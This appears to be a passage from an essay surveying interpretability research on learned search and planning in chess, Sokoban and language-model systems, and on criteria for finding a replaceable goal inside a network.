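A system can search explicitly and still be hard to retarget. The chess engine Stockfish searches quickly because it uses rules of thumb about which positions are winning. If an engineer changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those rules would misdirect its search.

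The same thing can happen to the plan lister. Suppose a programmer expects the target to stay in the north-east corner of the grid above, and speeds up the program by having it list only plans made of "north" and "east". From the south-west corner, it now succeeds on the 18th plan instead of the 90th, and it makes the same moves as the original from all eight open cells. But if an engineer then moves the target to the south-west corner and starts the robot in the north-east corner, the faster program tries all 510 of its plans, fails, and outputs "stay". Both programs have an explicit search and a represented objective, but only the original has a fully replaceable goal.

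### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

Programmers wrote the tree search in AlphaGo, but a neural network might also learn to search during training.

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a player's chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search, produced the training data by rating 15.3 billion moves from 10 million games, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it can't have simply memorised the answers. In a tournament between programs, it had a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced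 the data.

The code that runs this transformer scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one. The code contains no tree search, but the network might have learned to search, with its layers working through future moves before they produce a score.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a process in Leela's policy network, which is similar to the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues in design and strength. They ran it without tree search on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't. They found three kinds of evidence:

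- **Replacing internal values.** The network keeps a separate set of values for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the values for one square with values from a slightly different position. For the square where the player's second move would land, this could lower the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50 to 13 percent. The change in log odds averaged 1.88, compared with 0.55 for the most important of the 61 squares with no special role in the experiment.
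- **Cutting a connection.** One component often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading out the future move.** A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15 percent, so the probe was not doing all the work itself.

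The explicit-search criterion would require Leela to compare different lines of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test this, but Cruz (2025) did, using 609 puzzles, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. When Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered for one line of play, the network often switched to the alternative. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move. The mechanism varied with the position. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and in some other types of puzzle no single component had a strong effect.

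A network may look ahead correctly and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where an earlier layer had the right move but the final output didn't, and 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead was working normally.

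The late layers seemed to override the correct solution in favour of safer play. That solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

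Leela's look-ahead affects the output, unlike the search in the decoy navigator. But the rest of the network can override it, much as the other programs in the voting navigator can outvote any one of them. An engineer who found the look-ahead and assumed that the network would play the move it pointed to would be wrong about all the forgotten puzzles.

Finding look-ahead in this network doesn't show that more time would help it either, because it always runs through its 15 layers once. The full engine, which adds tree search, recovers the solutions to forgotten puzzles if it searches for long enough.

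### A Sokoban network that uses extra time

Some networks repeat the same layers several times before each action, so they can use extra computing time. One of them plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a version of this network on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would later push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's internal values than when given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

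To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They changed its internal values to mark the short route as unused and to start it along the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player's route: learned directions | Player's route: random directions | Box's route: learned directions | Box's route: random directions |
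|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The "directions" are those in which the researchers shifted the network's internal values. The random ones gave very uneven results, but on average they worked much less often.

Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. The routes the probes read from the network became more accurate during the wait. They then tested versions of the network from different points in training and found that the better the probes could read a version's plans, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given time to wait. This is a correlation, but it directly supports the idea that finding plans inside a system can predict whether extra computation will help.

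In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network plans. The network stores its plans in grids of numbers called channels, each usually representing one direction of movement. A high number on a square means that a box or the player will move in that direction from there. Some of the learned weights extend the planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route meets a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

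The researchers checked this by erasing what certain channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 channels that held routes cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still cut the rate by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Four other networks trained from different starting points had similar mechanisms.

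Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers modify the network. It had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend routes let it maintain longer plans and solve a 40-by-40 level.

This network resembles the distance spreader more than the plan lister, since it builds routes across the whole board at once. People who doubt that the distance spreader searches could also doubt that this network does. The network's world model isn't fully separable, because the weights that extend a plan also encode how each move changes a position. A strict criterion could therefore exclude the network, even though its plans predict how it responds to extra computation and to modification.

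Extra computation helps different searchers in different ways. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) studies systems in which a neural network predicts the results of actions and ordinary code searches for a sequence with a good predicted score. With the score unchanged, searching more widely and planning again during the task both increased success. In a task called Push-T, one large search over 9,000 sequences succeeded 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.1 percent for repeated small searches over 1,920 sequences. In a maze task, the repeated small searches succeeded more often, at 89.6 percent compared with 77.1 percent for the large search. After a wide search, using the score to make the final choice between candidates made little difference, so an engineer couldn't have predicted these results from the represented objective alone.

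### Plans inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it could still represent later words in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting the future word with a probe of the model's internal values is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a program that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and nobody would say that program plans.

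In one of their tests, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest got over 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, internal features for "accountant" were already active before it wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where models had got the article wrong made it much more likely. Strengthening random features did not help. Even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed, had some of these features.

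Longer plans were harder to find. Researchers had earlier found a representation of "rabbit" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that controlled both the rhyme at the end of a line and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of representation in Qwen-3 models, using 985 opening lines of couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

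*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports replicating the Claude result on open models. But it also reports that a family of methods that work on the main stream of values passing between a network's layers failed for planning, although they worked for factual recall. Failing to find a plan with one method is therefore weak evidence that a model has none. The paper also says that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning, but their own account is less positive.

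There is also evidence that neural networks can learn world models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the network's internal values. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

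As in Leela, a language model's internal representations may not determine its output. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a proposed solution to a planning problem was valid. Probes of the models' internal values were right 66 percent of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 percent. In 32 percent of all cases, the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong.

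### Where a language-model agent begins and ends

Developers often run a language model in a loop. Ordinary code gives the model a task, uses tools such as a web browser to carry out the actions the model outputs, and returns the results. The model may also write a plan and refer back to it. Whether such an agent contains a search depends on what we count as the program.

| What we count as the program | Where a search could be | What extra computation could mean |
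|---|---|---|
| The network producing one token | In its internal values | Usually nothing, because the number of layers is fixed |
| The model writing a whole text | In plans and alternatives that it writes down | A longer text |
| The model, the surrounding code and the tools | In code that collects several plans and selects one | More plans or more rounds |

Suppose the code prompts a model to write ten plans and score each one against a written goal, then carries out the plan with the best score. The agent as a whole meets the explicit-search criterion, even if the model only writes the next plausible word. An engineer can also replace the goal by editing one sentence. Someone who inspected only the model's weights would find neither the search nor the goal.

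This choice also changes which properties count as behavioural. A written plan is part of the model's output, so writing one is part of the model's behaviour. But the same plan is an internal state of the larger agent, because only the agent's actions are visible from outside.

Written plans are easier to read than a network's internal values, but they may not guide what the agent does. *Plan Before Search* (2026) studied models that learn to plan before they look up information. In one type of failure, the model followed the required format, but its reasoning had no connection to the questions in its plan. This failure is a written version of the decoy navigator, and an engineer can test for it the same way, by altering the plan.

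Running a model in a loop doesn't automatically add a search. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), outside code gave models a list of valid moves at each step of a puzzle and reminded them of their previous move. The code didn't compare plans, so the models had to do any searching themselves. None of them solved any of the puzzles. In every trial, GPT-5-Thinking returned to a position it had already visited, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 percent of trials. Newer models may do much better. Code that recorded every visited position and blocked moves back to it would have prevented these repeats without changing the models' weights.

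Training can also move the results of a search from the code into the weights. Leela's policy network learns to predict which moves the tree search will examine most. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to training reasoning models on their own successful chains of written reasoning. A network with no search at the start of training may therefore contain some look-ahead by the end, even if nobody changes the code around it.

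### Rating the criteria

The ratings in the table are for the four criteria from earlier sections. Most of the evidence comes from a few board games and puzzles, so the ratings may not hold for larger systems.

| Criterion | New inputs | Extra computation | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | Mixed: the Sokoban network also forms plans in unfamiliar levels, but Leela overrides some correct look-ahead | Good if the search can run for longer, as in AlphaZero; poor if the network has a fixed number of layers | Fair: changing the Sokoban network's plans changes its route, but a specialised search may not work for a new goal |
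| Represented objective | Mixed: it can suggest where a system is heading, but Leela's policy sometimes goes against its own value estimates | Poor: the benefit depends on the search that uses the objective | Fair: changing Leela's preference for safety changes its moves |
| Separable world model | Uncertain: nobody has isolated its contribution | Poor by itself: something has to use the model to plan | Good: editing the Othello network's board changes its predictions |
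| Replaceable goal | Poor: a dormant planner can pass without guiding the system | Poor: a full lookup table passes for its stored targets but gains nothing from more time | Good by definition, but with little evidence from trained networks |

In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela chose a wrong move even though its value estimate was higher for the position after the correct one. An engineer who found these estimates could reasonably treat them as the network's objective, but would then mispredict Leela's move in these puzzles if the policy network chose it.

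A replaceable goal would be the most useful property for Wentworth's proposal, but the experiments on trained networks barely test it. When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's plans, it took a different route but still pursued its original goal of pushing every box onto a target. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network plan further ahead, but towards the same kind of target. To show that the goal is replaceable, an experiment would have to make such a network competently pursue a different outcome, such as pushing every box into a corner, in levels that were new to it.
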